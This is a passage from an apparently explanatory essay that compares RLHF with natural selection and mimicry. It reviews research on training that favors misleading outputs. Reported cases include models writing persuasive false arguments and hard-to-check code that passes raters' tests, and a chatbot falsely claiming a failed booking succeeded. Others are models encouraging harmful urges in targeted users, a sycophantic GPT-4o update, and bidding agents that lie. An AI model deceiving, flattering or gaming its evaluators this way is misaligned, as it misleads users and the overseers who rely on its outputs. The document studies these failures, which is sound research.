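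For illustration, suppose a model gives a misleading answer 5% of the time and a correct one 95% of the time. The reward model scores the misleading answer 0.9 and the correct one 0.6, and β is 0.1. The odds of the misleading answer start at 1 to 19. Training multiplies them by exp(0.3/0.1), or about 20, which makes them slightly better than even. The misleading answer now has a share of about 51%. Everything depends on the ratio of the reward gap to the penalty:

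| β | Final share of the misleading answer |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 12.5% |
| 0.2 | 19.1% |
| 0.1 | 51.4% |
| 0.05 | 95.5% |

With β at 0.1, the average reward rises from 0.615 to 0.754 while the share of correct answers falls by almost half, so a developer who watches only the reward sees a clear improvement.

The equivalence concerns where training ends up, not how it gets there. Without a penalty, selection would continue past 51% until the misleading answer made up almost the whole population. The penalty works more like steady mutation that keeps bringing back the original mix. Garrido-Merchán describes a similar learning rule, in which a reward for randomness acts as mutation and pulls all actions back toward equal shares. Practical algorithms also only approximate the ideal optimum, as *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes, so a given training run may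 fall short of the percentages in the table, which are what the objective rewards.

Selection can also act without any training. In best-of-N sampling, a developer has the model write N answers and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. In the example above, choosing the best of 14 answers would give a misleading one about 51% of the time, which is the chance that at least one of the 14 is misleading. The size of the reward gap doesn't matter here, so a lead of 0.01 would have the same effect as a lead of 0.3.

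All of this assumes that an output earns the same reward however common it becomes. A fixed reward model meets this assumption because it scores each output on its own. Developers can deliberately break it by adding a bonus for variety, perhaps to stop one misleading output from taking over. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, found that GRPO weakens such a bonus. GRPO is a popular algorithm that samples a group of outputs for each prompt and compares each output's reward with the group's average. An unusual output earns a bonus, but it also makes the other outputs in its group more unusual, which raises the average it must beat. Only three-sevenths of the intended bonus reaches the policy with groups of eight, a third with groups of four, and none with pairs.

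### Sycophancy and Price's equation

The same formula explains how training can increase sycophancy, the tendency to affirm what a user believes even when it is false. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, start from the ideal policy under the KL penalty and ask when it agrees with false beliefs more often than the reference policy did. (They write β for the inverse of the penalty strength, so their formulas look different from those here.) The change in the rate of agreement on a prompt is:

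Cov(agreement, exp(r/β)) / Z

The covariance and Z, the average of exp(r/β), are both computed over the reference policy's outputs. Sycophancy on that prompt rises exactly when agreeing answers have above-average weights.

Biologists have used an equation of this form for decades. Price's equation, as Frank (2025) states it in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, divides the change in a population's average trait into two parts:

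change in average trait = Cov(w, trait) + E(w × change in trait)

Here w is relative fitness, scaled so that its average is 1, and E stands for an average. The first term of Price's equation is selection, and the second covers changes between parent and offspring. If exp(r/β)/Z is the relative fitness of an output, the condition for sycophancy is the first term. The second term is zero because an output is the same text before and after training. In the example, the misleading answer's relative fitness is about 10.3 and the correct answer's is about 0.51. The covariance is 0.46, which is the misleading answer's rise from 5% to 51%.

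This match is not strong evidence that training resembles evolution. Frank stresses that Price's equation describes change without assuming anything about its causes, so any process that reweights a set of variants will satisfy it. Shapira and colleagues' result is informative because it specifies the weights, and therefore what a developer would have to measure.

The formula also shows that selection needs variation. For a trait that an output either has or lacks, the covariance contains the factor p(1 − p), where p is the trait's initial share. If the reference policy almost always corrects a certain false belief, there are few answers agreeing with that belief for training to make more common.

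The bias has to come from the raters. Shapira and colleagues show that only comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one can give agreement a higher average reward. When training pushes the model gently (large β), that average decides whether sycophancy grows. When training pushes harder, the best-scoring answers matter more than the average. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers are tactful, and raters prefer them to a correction 60% of the time. The other one in ten is crude flattery, which raters prefer only 1% of the time. A reward model fitted to these choices would score the correction 0, tactful agreement about 0.4 and crude flattery about −4.6. On average, agreement scores slightly worse than correction. Yet if 20% of the model's answers agree at first, training with β at 1 raises this to 25%, and training with β at 0.1 raises it to 93%. A developer who checked only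 whether agreement earned less on average would miss this increase, which happens because training removes the crude flattery and makes tactful agreement more common.

Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters may prefer agreement because it seems kinder or because they share the user's misconception. They conjecture that the problem is worst when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers. Reward models have evidently learned some preference of this kind. When users pressed a false claim, public reward models scored agreement above correction on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts.

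### A game with a biased judge

Mattsson (2025), in *An Evolutionary Perspective on AI Alignment*, applies the replicator equation to RLHF in a different way. Two populations of models meet in pairs before a human judge, and each model is either aligned or misaligned. The judge divides one point between them, and the first model's share is given first:

| | Second model aligned | Second model misaligned |
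|---|---|---|
| First model aligned | a, b | 1 − ε, ε |
| First model misaligned | ε, 1 − ε | c, d |

If only one of the two models is aligned, it gets nearly the whole point, with ε allowing for the judge's mistakes. If they behave alike, a neutral judge splits the point about evenly. Each model therefore scores higher by being aligned, whatever the other does, and both populations become aligned.

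The outcome changes if the judge strongly dislikes the first model. Suppose ε is 0.1, and the first model gets only 0.05 whenever the two behave alike. It then does better against an aligned opponent by being misaligned, since the judge's mistakes earn it 0.1. Mattsson concludes that there is a stable outcome in which the first population becomes misaligned while the second stays aligned.

It is not quite stable with these payoffs. Once the first model is misaligned, the second earns 0.9 by staying aligned but could earn 0.95 by becoming misaligned too, because the judge prefers the second model in any even match. The first model would then do better by returning to alignment, so the two populations keep cycling. Over time, an average of about 94% of the first population is misaligned and about 94% of the second is aligned, so Mattsson's conclusion holds as an average. It holds without qualification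 if the judge is biased only when both models are aligned.

However, the bias required is extreme. The judge must prefer the second model more than 90% of the time when both behave well, and misalignment then helps a model only through the judge's errors. Raising ε above one half is a simpler change to the game, and it more closely resembles the false grasp and the tactful flatterer. The judge then usually prefers the misaligned model, and both populations become misaligned even if the judge has no favorite. Mattsson excludes this case by treating ε as a small error rate.

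Mattsson also points out that when two answers are equally accurate, the judge's choice cannot reinforce accuracy, so it reinforces whatever else differs, such as brevity or an authoritative voice. This is one way a model can acquire the uniformly confident tone discussed earlier without any rater preferring a wrong answer to a right one.

The judge's preferences in this game are fixed numbers in the table, so the judge never learns from experience with misaligned models. The game can therefore show what a given bias leads to, but not whether the bias would last, because that depends on whether raters find out about their mistakes.

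### Where training and evolution differ

Garrido-Merchán complains that papers on learning and games often present loose analogies as identities. The link between training and the replicator equation is a theorem for one prompt with a fixed list of outputs, each with its own logit. A language model instead produces all its outputs, for all prompts, from one set of parameters, so training that makes one output more likely also changes the probabilities of others.

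Barzdukas and colleagues built a small model to show how much this can matter. They trained it to answer multiple-choice questions as either of two characters, Alice and Bob. Alice answered questions labeled A correctly and refused to answer those labeled B, and Bob did the reverse. At first the model used each character about half the time. The researchers then rewarded correct answers on questions labeled A. After that, the model almost always answered as Alice, and its accuracy on those questions rose from 40% to 63%. Its accuracy on questions labeled B, which were otherwise identical, fell from 40% to zero, although the researchers had never rewarded refusals.

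This resembles pleiotropy, in which one gene affects several traits, so selection on one trait changes the others. We therefore cannot treat each prompt as a separate population. If raters approved of invented quotations in answers to history questions, the model might also invent quotations in medical answers that no rater ever saw. An honest habit could spread in the same way. Which of these happens depends on how the model groups situations together, which the replicator equation does not describe. The experiment shows that such spillover is possible, but it does not show that spillover is usual, because the researchers linked the two behaviors on purpose.

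The source of new variants also differs. *Manifold Trajectories in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) shows that the replicator equation cannot create any, because a type with a share of zero stays at zero. Evolution gets new types from mutations, which arise whether or not they would help. Training gets variety from random sampling, but it then uses differences in reward to calculate a direction of improvement and moves all the parameters that way at once. Frank shows that the same general equation covers both processes, although a population's direction comes from differences among its members, while a gradient method calculates it from the slope at a single point. Training can therefore build up a misleading trait in far fewer steps than a species that relies on chance mutations.

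Gradient-based training can nevertheless get stuck in the same way as natural selection. Both are unlikely to produce a deception that works only once several parts are in place if each part alone lowers ratings or, in natural selection, fitness.

Developers can change the rules during training, and evolution has no counterpart to them. When OpenAI's researchers noticed the false grasps, they drew white lines across the robot's scene to help raters. Birds get no such help in telling hoverflies from wasps. Shapira and colleagues work out the smallest such intervention against sycophancy, which is to reduce the reward for agreeing answers by just enough to stop agreement from increasing. In the example with rewards of 0.9 and 0.6, a penalty of 0.3 on the misleading answer would keep its share at 5%. But training would need an automatic way to detect agreement, and the policy could learn to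 agree in ways the detector misses.

RLHF is closer to animal breeding than to natural selection in that developers tend to step in when they notice something wrong. Predictions about where selection leads in the long run therefore apply only while developers leave the setup alone. Their interventions remove misleading outputs that are easy to notice, so those that survive several rounds of correction are likely to be hard for developers as well as raters to detect.

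### Selection among released models

The competing variants discussed so far are outputs of a single model, but whole models also compete. Developers choose which version to release, customers choose which to use, and later models inherit the parameters, training data and design of successful ones. A deceptive trait could spread at this level even if no single training run reinforced it.

In *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, Eicher (2026) simulates this kind of selection. Each simulated model holds a set of beliefs, and each belief has a true value and an effect on the model's score in an alignment test. A belief counts as deceptive if it does harm but improves the score. Models with higher scores leave more copies in the next generation. When 10% of the available beliefs came from a cluster designed to be deceptive, about 32% of the beliefs in the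 final population were deceptive. Part of that gap comes from the counting method, because some beliefs from other clusters also met the definition at the start.

Eicher then tried several remedies. Better evaluators reduced deception but also lowered the models' test scores, which developers might be reluctant to accept. Tests that changed to target common deceptive beliefs lowered the population's true value. Only a combination of better evaluators, changing tests and random mutation reduced deception while keeping scores level. In these simulations, deception depended mainly on how closely test scores followed true value, and selecting harder for high scores made little difference unless mutation supplied new beliefs. The beliefs are abstract numbers, so the percentages are weak evidence about real models.

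Selection at the two levels can work in opposite directions because the payoffs differ. Within training, an output succeeds by pleasing raters, who spend a short time on it. A released model has to keep its customers, some of whom will eventually act on its wrong answers and discover the errors. Suppose two models start with equal market shares, and training raises their rates of misleading answers from 5% to 51% and 19%, as in the table above for β at 0.1 and 0.2. The average rate is then about 35%. If customers notice and the worse model's share drops to 30%, about 29% of the answers people receive are misleading. Competition between the models has reversed only about a fifth of the increase from training. If customers are as easily misled as raters, competition will reverse none of it, and may add to it by favoring the model that misleads them more.

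## Experiments on whether training for approval produces misleading outputs

Training will favor misleading outputs if they earn more approval than honest ones, but only experiments can show whether they earn more. Some experiments count a model's false statements before and after training, while others count how often people believe something false after seeing its outputs. Neither count shows that a model deceives in the functional sense, which requires that training reinforced an output because it misled. For example, a model may make more false statements after training only because it makes more statements.

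Telling raters the truth before they rate, as suggested earlier for invented quotations, would help show why an output spread. Few studies have done this, but several come close enough to be informative.

### More convincing but no more correct

The best-known experiment with human raters is *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), which used two tasks. In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage several thousand words long, taken from the QuALITY dataset, and argued for its choice. In the programming task, the model wrote programs to solve puzzles from the APPS collection. A program counted as correct only if it passed all of the puzzle's tests, and a puzzle had 34 tests on average.

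Training used automatic rewards in place of human raters. For the reading task, Wen and colleagues trained one reward model on people's judgments of arguments about such passages, and another on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two AI models. They had too few human judgments to train a reward model for programs, so they studied how people check programs and found that they typically wrote two or three simple tests for each. Training therefore rewarded any program that passed the puzzle's two easiest tests. This rule matched a rater's verdicts almost as well as another rater did.

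They then hired 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience to judge outputs from before and after training, without telling them which was which. The readers had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage. The students had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

In every setting, training increased approval but barely changed how often the model was correct:

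| Setting | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Raters' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model for this task | 6.0 | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Approval of wrong outputs rose by 24.1 percentage points in the first setting and 18.3 points in programming. These figures cover only questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so harder questions cannot explain the rise. In the first setting, readers were wrong more often than right, which is worse than random guessing.

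The raters had not become careless, since readers used their full three minutes in both cases and students spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model. Instead, the errors had become harder to spot. Before training, the model often exposed its errors by inventing irrelevant evidence, or by starting with a defense of one answer and ending with a defense of the other. After training, its invented quotations and statistics supported the answer it had chosen.

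The trained model's programs became harder to read, with fewer of the small named functions that programmers use to divide up a task. On one puzzle, the original model's program passed 58.1% of the tests and the trained model's passed 32.6%. The original program was laid out clearly enough for the rater to see that it failed to handle one condition. The trained model's program was too tangled to check by reading, so the rater wrote three tests of their own, and the program passed them all.

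In a further experiment, Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, and approval of wrong outputs rose far less. The results therefore show that the imperfect reward, rather than training in general, made outputs more misleading to real people. They don't show which imperfection was responsible.

### A reward that could not depend on the truth

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found a likely answer in the experiment's code. The reward models for the reading task were given the question, the two answers and the model's argument, but not the story. They could reward an argument for sounding right but couldn't check it against the story.

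The model in training was also poorly placed to answer the questions, because the code cut each story off after 482 tokens, or a few hundred words. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o check the remaining text and estimated that 86 to 89% of the questions could not be answered from it. When they reran the training, the model learned to answer with the same letter about 98% of the time. This policy makes sense if the model cannot determine which answer is right and would get no extra reward for doing so.

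They then corrected one setting, the reading task with the general reward model. They gave the whole story to both the model and the reward model, switched to a newer model that could handle long texts, and had it reason before answering. With these changes, training raised accuracy from about 49% to over 70%.

The programming task had similar but milder faults. The code cut off roughly a third of the puzzle descriptions and limited the length of programs, which may have encouraged dense, hard-to-read programs. Chandna and colleagues did not correct this task, but they would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the effect. The programming result is therefore more reliable than the reading result.

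Wen and colleagues replied that the flaws in the reward models were deliberate. They argued that people with little time cannot check a long article, so a reward model that isn't given the article fairly imitates real supervision. They added that cutting off long inputs is common in this kind of training, and that they had never rewarded or asked for deception.

The last point is fair, but the first is only partly convincing. The readers in their study had the passage in front of them, though only for three minutes, so the reward model had less information than the people it stood in for. Real ratings can be poor in other ways. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) secretly swapped people's stated preferences between texts, and people did not notice 91% of the swaps. Preferences held this loosely are a weak guide to quality, but they favor persuasive falsehoods only if raters' mistakes tend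 to be in that direction.

Chandna and colleagues did not rerun the human study, so their correction does not show that training leaves people harder to mislead. Even at 72% accuracy, more than a quarter of the answers are wrong, and those answers might be more convincing than before. Suppose accuracy rose from 49% to 72% while approval of wrong answers rose, as in the original study, from 46.7% to 70.2%. Readers would then approve a wrong answer on about 20% of all questions, down from 24%, but they would find the remaining errors harder to spot.

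Chandna and colleagues also ran a version that kept the newer model and the other changes but withheld the stories again. Accuracy stayed near chance. They report that "reward hacking", meaning reward rising while accuracy falls, had disappeared. But accuracy on a two-way choice has little room to fall below chance, and arguments can become more persuasive while it stays there. Testing whether these arguments did would require human readers.

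In the reading experiment, training favored misleading arguments where the model could not learn the right answer and the reward could not detect it, but increased correctness where it could be both learned and rewarded.

It is less clear whether both conditions are necessary. Chandna and colleagues fixed the two problems together and did not test giving the story to the model but not the reward model. That test would be closer to the usual situation, in which the model is knowledgeable and the rater is hurried. The robot that only seemed to grasp an object suggests that a blind spot in the ratings can be enough to produce misleading outputs, since nothing hid the object from the robot.

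### Ratings before and after the outcome

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) came closest to letting evaluators learn the truth before rating. They built a simulated shop in which a customer needs a product with a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and has to ask a chatbot which products have it. During training, a larger language model played the customer and compared pairs of conversations. In one version, it judged them immediately, and in the other, it first learned whether the product it had bought met its requirement.

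The two versions produced very different chatbots from the same starting model. In one example, no television in the shop had 8K resolution. The chatbot trained on immediate judgments told the customer that two did, while the one trained on later judgments said none did.

Liang and colleagues then had 200 people shop with one chatbot or the other. Immediately after the conversation, they rated the two almost equally, at 3.74 and 3.69 out of 5. After buyers learned whether their purchase met the requirement, the average rating of the chatbot trained on immediate judgments fell to 2.65, while the other's was 3.71. The regret rate, based on whether buyers would return the product, was 64% for the first chatbot and 23% for the second.

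Liang and colleagues also scored the purchases. An unsuitable product scored −1, no purchase scored 0, and the cheapest suitable product scored 1. Customers of the chatbot trained on immediate judgments averaged −0.16, so they would have done better to buy nothing. Customers of the other chatbot averaged 0.43.

This experiment provides evidence that the chatbot made false claims, that people acted on them, and that training selected for their misleading effect. The drop in ratings alone would not establish selection, because people may rate a chatbot lower when a product disappoints them. The comparison between the two training methods is stronger evidence, because false claims had an advantage when the evaluator judged before discovering the mistake but not when it judged afterward.

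The main weakness is that a language model did the judging during training, and people took part only at the end. Lying was also unusually rewarding in the shop because customers had no other source of information about the products.

### Feedback from users

Chandna and colleagues accepted that training on human feedback can encourage deception. Carroll had helped lead an earlier study of this effect, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024), which examined ratings from users, who judge answers to their own questions, rather than from paid evaluators.

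Williams and colleagues started with a small model that had already been through safety training. Another language model simulated the users and rated each conversation thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers trained the first model on these ratings, collected new conversations, and repeated the process.

In one scenario, a user asked the model to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error the user couldn't see. Users tended to give a thumbs-down if the model mentioned the error. The model learned to say the booking had succeeded. Sometimes it instead questioned whether the user really wanted to travel.

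The researchers then had another AI model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the false confirmations, but the model began talking users out of the booking instead. The filter had removed the most recognizable lie, and training had favored a subtler way to avoid admitting the failure.

The false confirmations are a case of selection for a misleading effect, at least in simulation. They earned approval because the user didn't know about the error, while admitting the error lost approval. But no real person took part, so the study cannot show how many people would have been fooled, or for how long.

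In another scenario, simulated users told the model about harmful urges, such as a wish to take drugs, and some rewarded it for encouraging those urges. Even when only 2% of users did so, the model learned to encourage them and give everyone else sensible advice. It identified the users who would reward encouragement from descriptions of their character. Its scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity barely changed.

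In this scenario, training selected for encouraging a certain kind of user. Some of that encouragement was probably misleading about the risks, but the users wanted to hear it and might have approved even if they had fully understood the risks. This scenario is therefore weaker evidence than the booking scenario that training selects for deception, although the behavior was arguably more dangerous.

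In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users. The model also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company finished releasing the update on April 25 and began to withdraw it on April 28.

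Before the release, the update did well in automated tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI went with the users' favorable response. None of its release checks tested specifically for sycophancy. An earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), attributed the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback.

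The episode is not conclusive, partly because the update changed several things at once, including how the model used its memory of past conversations. OpenAI could say only that the changes together had probably weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The company published no count of false statements and no measure of what users came to believe, and people can enjoy flattery without believing it. The episode shows that favorable ratings can mislead a developer, but not that users gave those ratings because the model had misled them.

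### When falsehood is a by-product

Training can also make false statements more common without favoring them for being false. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports signs of this in experiments where chatbots tried to change the minds of almost 77,000 adults in the UK on political issues.

The researchers trained a reward model on more than 56,000 of these conversations to predict how much a reply would shift a person's opinion. At each turn, they used best-of-N sampling to choose from at least 12 drafts the reply with the highest predicted effect. Among open-source models, this increased the shift in opinion by 2.3 percentage points and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points.

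The rest of the evidence suggests that falsehoods did not themselves make chatbots more persuasive. The most persuasive chatbots made the most factual claims, and chatbots that made more claims tended to get more of them wrong. After adjusting for the total number of claims, Hackenburg and colleagues found no sign that more inaccurate claims made a chatbot more persuasive. When they told one chatbot to use fabricated information, its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 percentage points, but it did not become significantly more persuasive.

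That last test was rather weak, because 2.5 points is a small difference. Still, the results are consistent with selection for a large quantity of information, with inaccuracy as a side effect. People changed their opinions after conversations that contained more false claims, but the study does not show that the false claims caused the change.

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small models to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts for simulated audiences. They trained each model on whichever version of its text most of the audience preferred. Disinformation in one model's social media posts rose from 1.7% of posts to 4.8%, a 188.6% increase. The other model's rate fell from 7.8% to 5.5% under the same training method. Falsehood increased in most of their comparisons, but from low levels.

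They also showed people pairs of sales pitches, one from before training and one from after. People preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%. But training had raised the share of this model's pitches that misrepresented the product only from 2.3% to 2.6%. That increase is much too small to explain a preference 6 points above an even split, so most of the added appeal must have come from something other than misrepresentation.

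*Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) shows how an irrelevant trait can spread when a model is trained on rankings of its answers. The researchers first trained a model so that its better answers tended to contain the word "AI" and its worse answers did not. They then had GPT-4.1 rank the model's answers by helpfulness and harmlessness, and trained the model further on those rankings. The share of answers containing the word rose from 19% to 100%.

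When Hahm and colleagues gave the ranking model pairs of answers with similar content, it ranked the one without the word "AI" higher in 79% of cases. Human raters mostly chose answers with the word when they ranked the model's outputs, because those answers were better. When the researchers made answers with and without the word equally good, choosing the best of up to 16 answers no longer made the word more common.

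Biologists call this hitchhiking. A gene that does nothing useful can spread because it lies close to a useful gene on the same chromosome, so organisms tend to inherit the two together. Raters selected for quality, and the word came with it. The study therefore shows neither falsehood nor selection for a misleading effect. Hahm and colleagues got similar results in best-of-N selection with brand promotion and with claims that one sex is superior to the other, so a falsehood could presumably hitchhike too.

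Training may later reward a hitchhiking trait directly. The reward model trained on these rankings scored answers with "AI" higher in 77% of matched pairs. Hahm and colleagues then used a reward model trained on the same rankings to train fresh models in which the word had no link to quality. In one of them, the share of answers containing the word still rose from 10% to 21%. Training could likewise come to directly reward a falsehood that first spread with good answers, even if no rater had ever preferred it.

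The researchers built the link between the word and quality on purpose, and they leave open whether such links arise in ordinary training. Other researchers can still use their method to test whether training favors a misleading trait for its own sake, by breaking the trait's link with quality and checking whether the trait still spreads.

### Agents that rewrite their own strategies

*Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) uses the language of evolution more freely than the other studies, but its procedure is less like natural selection. AI agents competed for contracts in 50 invented business scenarios. Each agent had a private description of its true abilities, costs and limits, and made public claims to a client. GPT-4o played the client and also audited the claims by comparing them with the private descriptions.

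After a bidding session, an agent reflected and rewrote the instructions it gave itself. It did this only once, and the underlying model did not change. When the researchers didn't say whether deception was allowed, GPT-5's win rate rose from 6% to 48%, and the share of its turns that contained deception rose from 64% to 78%.

These agents were already deceptive before they revised anything. GPT-5 had made at least one false claim in 94% of sessions, so that share could not rise much. The number of deceptive claims per session rose only from 3.46 to 3.92, which is too small an increase to easily explain a win rate eight times as high. The agents may have learned to lie better, or to bid better in ways unrelated to lying.

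The study lacks a clear comparison with honest agents, which would have been useful. Ying and colleagues encouraged some agents to revise their strategies toward honesty, and one of these, based on Gemini, won every contract. But the auditor counted more deceptive claims per session from this agent than from agents without such guidance, though it made them in fewer turns. Ying and colleagues interpret this as the extra rhetorical effort that honesty requires, but by their own definition of the measure, it means that the agent was still lying.

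Bidders in the study made many false statements, and the AI client often chose the bidders that made them. The study does not show selection for misleading effects in the sense that applies to orchids or to training on ratings, because no process tried many variants and kept the successful ones. The agents' written reflections instead suggest that they considered deception and chose it, which would make the deception planned.

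Ying and colleagues conclude that deception is an evolutionarily stable strategy, meaning that once almost everyone has adopted it, no rare alternative can beat it. To test this, they would have needed to put a few honest bidders among many deceptive ones and use a client that could change its mind about bidders' promises. Their client chose based only on what the bidders said in public and never found out which promises were false.

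## Mimicry and why deception pays less as it becomes common

Deceptive mimicry is rarely an evolutionarily stable strategy. A mimic exploits a response that receivers make because it usually benefits them. Each additional mimic reduces that benefit, until receivers do better by not responding. Biologists call this negative frequency dependence, meaning that a trait becomes less successful as it becomes more common. Whether it also limits misleading AI outputs depends on what a rater loses by approving one and whether the rater's behavior can change.

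### Batesian, Müllerian and aggressive mimicry

Hoverflies are Batesian mimics, harmless animals that escape predators by resembling a harmful or unpleasant one. They are named after Henry Walter Bates, who described such butterflies from the Amazon in 1862. *Hypotheses for the Adaptive Maintenance of Phenotypic Polymorphisms* (Falk, Webster and Rubenstein, 2026) recounts the classic experiment on this kind of mimicry. Brower fed starlings ordinary mealworms and similar-looking ones dipped in bitter quinine. Almost all of the edible mealworms survived when they were rare, but a smaller proportion survived as they became more common.

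Falk and colleagues distinguish this from a simple advantage of being rare. Predators often get used to hunting the most common form of a prey species and overlook the others, whatever they look like. A mimic's success depends instead on the ratio of mimics to members of the model species. The bonus for varied outputs described earlier creates only the simple advantage of rarity, because it disfavors any common output, true or false.

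In Müllerian mimicry, two harmful species share a warning pattern, as the monarch and the viceroy do, so the pattern doesn't mislead predators about whether the prey is harmful. Fritz Müller assumed that predators kill a roughly fixed number of animals before they learn to avoid a pattern. Suppose that number is 500, and the two species have populations of 9,000 and 1,000. With separate patterns, they lose 5.6% and 50% of their members. With a shared pattern, they lose 500 between them, or 5% each. Both species benefit, the rarer one far more, and the protection improves as the pattern becomes more common.

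An aggressive mimic benefits when the receiver comes closer. On coral reefs, cleaner wrasses eat parasites off the skin of larger fish, which hold still for them. The bluestriped fangblenny resembles a young cleaner wrasse but tears flesh and scales off these fish. The *Photuris* firefly is another aggressive mimic.

| Type | What the receiver does | The costly mistake | Effect of more look-alikes of this type |
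|---|---|---|---|
| Batesian | Avoids the signal | Attacking the model species | Each mimic is less safe |
| Aggressive | Approaches the signal | Approaching a mimic | Each mimic succeeds less often |
| Müllerian | Avoids the signal | Attacking either species | Each animal is safer |

A rater resembles the fish or the male firefly more than the bird. The comparison with birds and wasps worked well for explaining how a cue becomes a signal, but a bird leaves a wasp alone, whereas a rater approves what looks like good work. Raising the stakes therefore has the opposite effect on a rater.

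### When a receiver should stop responding

Take the bird first. Let m be the share of mimics among all the look-alikes it meets, counting both the mimics and the model species. Eating a mimic gains the bird b, and attacking a member of the model species costs it c. If it cannot tell them apart, attacking a look-alike earns on average

m × b − (1 − m) × c

and leaving it alone earns nothing. The bird therefore does best to avoid all look-alikes as long as

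m < c / (b + c)

For a rater, let m be the share of misleading outputs among all outputs that look like good work. Approving good work gains G and approving bad work loses L, so approval earns on average (1 − m) × G − m × L. It is worth giving as long as

m < G / (G + L)

The costly mistake appears in the numerator of the bird's limit but only in the denominator of the rater's. If the benefit is 1 in both cases, the limits are:

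| Cost of the mistake | Bird avoids look-alikes up to | Rater approves look-alikes up to |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% mimics | 50% misleading |
| 4 | 80% mimics | 20% misleading |
| 9 | 90% mimics | 10% misleading |

A more painful wasp sting gives hoverflies more protection, because a bird makes the serious mistake only by attacking. Even if four out of five striped insects were harmless, the bird would still be right to avoid them all. A rater makes the serious mistake by trusting, so when the stakes are higher, a smaller share of misleading outputs is enough reason to stop trusting the source. Someone choosing a film can tolerate many bad recommendations, but someone checking drug doses should stop relying on a source that is only occasionally wrong.

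Below the limit, mimics do well and tend to spread. Above it, receivers do better to stop responding, and the mimics lose their advantage. If receivers can estimate m reasonably well, which is a large assumption, the share of mimics should stay near the limit. At that point, the rater gains nothing on average from approving outputs, because the losses from misleading outputs cancel the gains from correct ones.

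Fireflies only seem to break this rule, because a male can meet a predator without being eaten. In the invented figures used earlier, a third of the flashes he sees come from predators. If every such meeting were fatal, approaching would be worthwhile only if the harm of being eaten were less than twice the benefit of a mate, which is hard to believe. *Deceptive Seduction by Femme Fatale Fireflies and Its Avoidance by Males* (Maquitico, Coronado and colleagues, 2024) reports 92 observations of hunting *Photuris* females in a Mexican forest, of which only 9 ended in a capture. Several males often came near a single female, so the risk to each was lower still. The males hovered within a meter, exchanging signals for minutes without coming closer, which they did not do with females of their own species.

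The loss L is therefore the loss from dying multiplied by the chance of capture. Suppose a male loses ten times as much by dying as he gains by mating. If every approach to a predator were fatal, he should stop responding once predators sent more than 9% of the flashes. If one approach in ten is fatal, the limit rises to 50%. The same arithmetic applies to a programmer who tests AI-written code before using it. Testing reduces the harm from each bad program, so the programmer can reasonably keep accepting code from a model that produces more bad programs.

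Receivers can also inspect a signal before acting on it. Suppose a check always reveals the truth but reduces the rater's payoff by k. A rater who checks and then approves only good work gets an average payoff of (1 − m) × G − k. This beats both blind approval and blind rejection when m lies between k/L and 1 − k/G. With G at 1, L at 4 and k at 0.2, checking is the best option when between 5% and 80% of the look-alikes are misleading. Below that range, blind approval does better because there is too little misleading work to catch. Above it, blind rejection does better because there is too little good work to find.

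Birds often taste suspicious prey and spit it out if it is unpleasant. In the experiment reported in *Avian predators taste reject mimetic prey in relation to their signal reliability*, they did this most when mimics made up 40% or 60% of the prey, and least when mimics were rare or very common.

### The share of mimics or the number of model animals

*Frequency dependence shapes the adaptive landscape of imperfect Batesian mimicry* (Finkbeiner, Salazar and colleagues, 2018) tested the prediction in the wild with paper butterflies whose soft plasticine bodies kept the marks of birds' beaks. The researchers put out 500 copies of a presumed mimic and 500 of its model species at a site in each of two countries. In Costa Rica, where the two species are about equally common, birds attacked 56 copies of the mimic and 30 of the model species. In Ecuador, where the model species is much more common,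 they attacked 9 copies of the mimic and 10 of the model species.

Copies of a harmless butterfly without the pattern served as a baseline. Birds attacked 52 of them in Costa Rica and 17 in Ecuador, so the mimic's pattern gave it no protection in Costa Rica and cut attacks by about half in Ecuador. This is what the rule predicts, but the evidence comes from only two sites, with few attacks in Ecuador. The model species' bad taste is also only inferred from the plants its caterpillars eat.

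*Optimal-Foraging Predator Favors Commensalistic Batesian Mimicry* (Honma, Takakura and Nishida, 2008) simulates predators that learn from each meal, gradually forget, and eat a look-alike only if they expect it to be at least as good as their other food. In the simulation, the risk to both mimics and model species depended much more on the absolute density of the model species than on its ratio to mimics. When other food was plentiful, adding mimics did the model species no harm.

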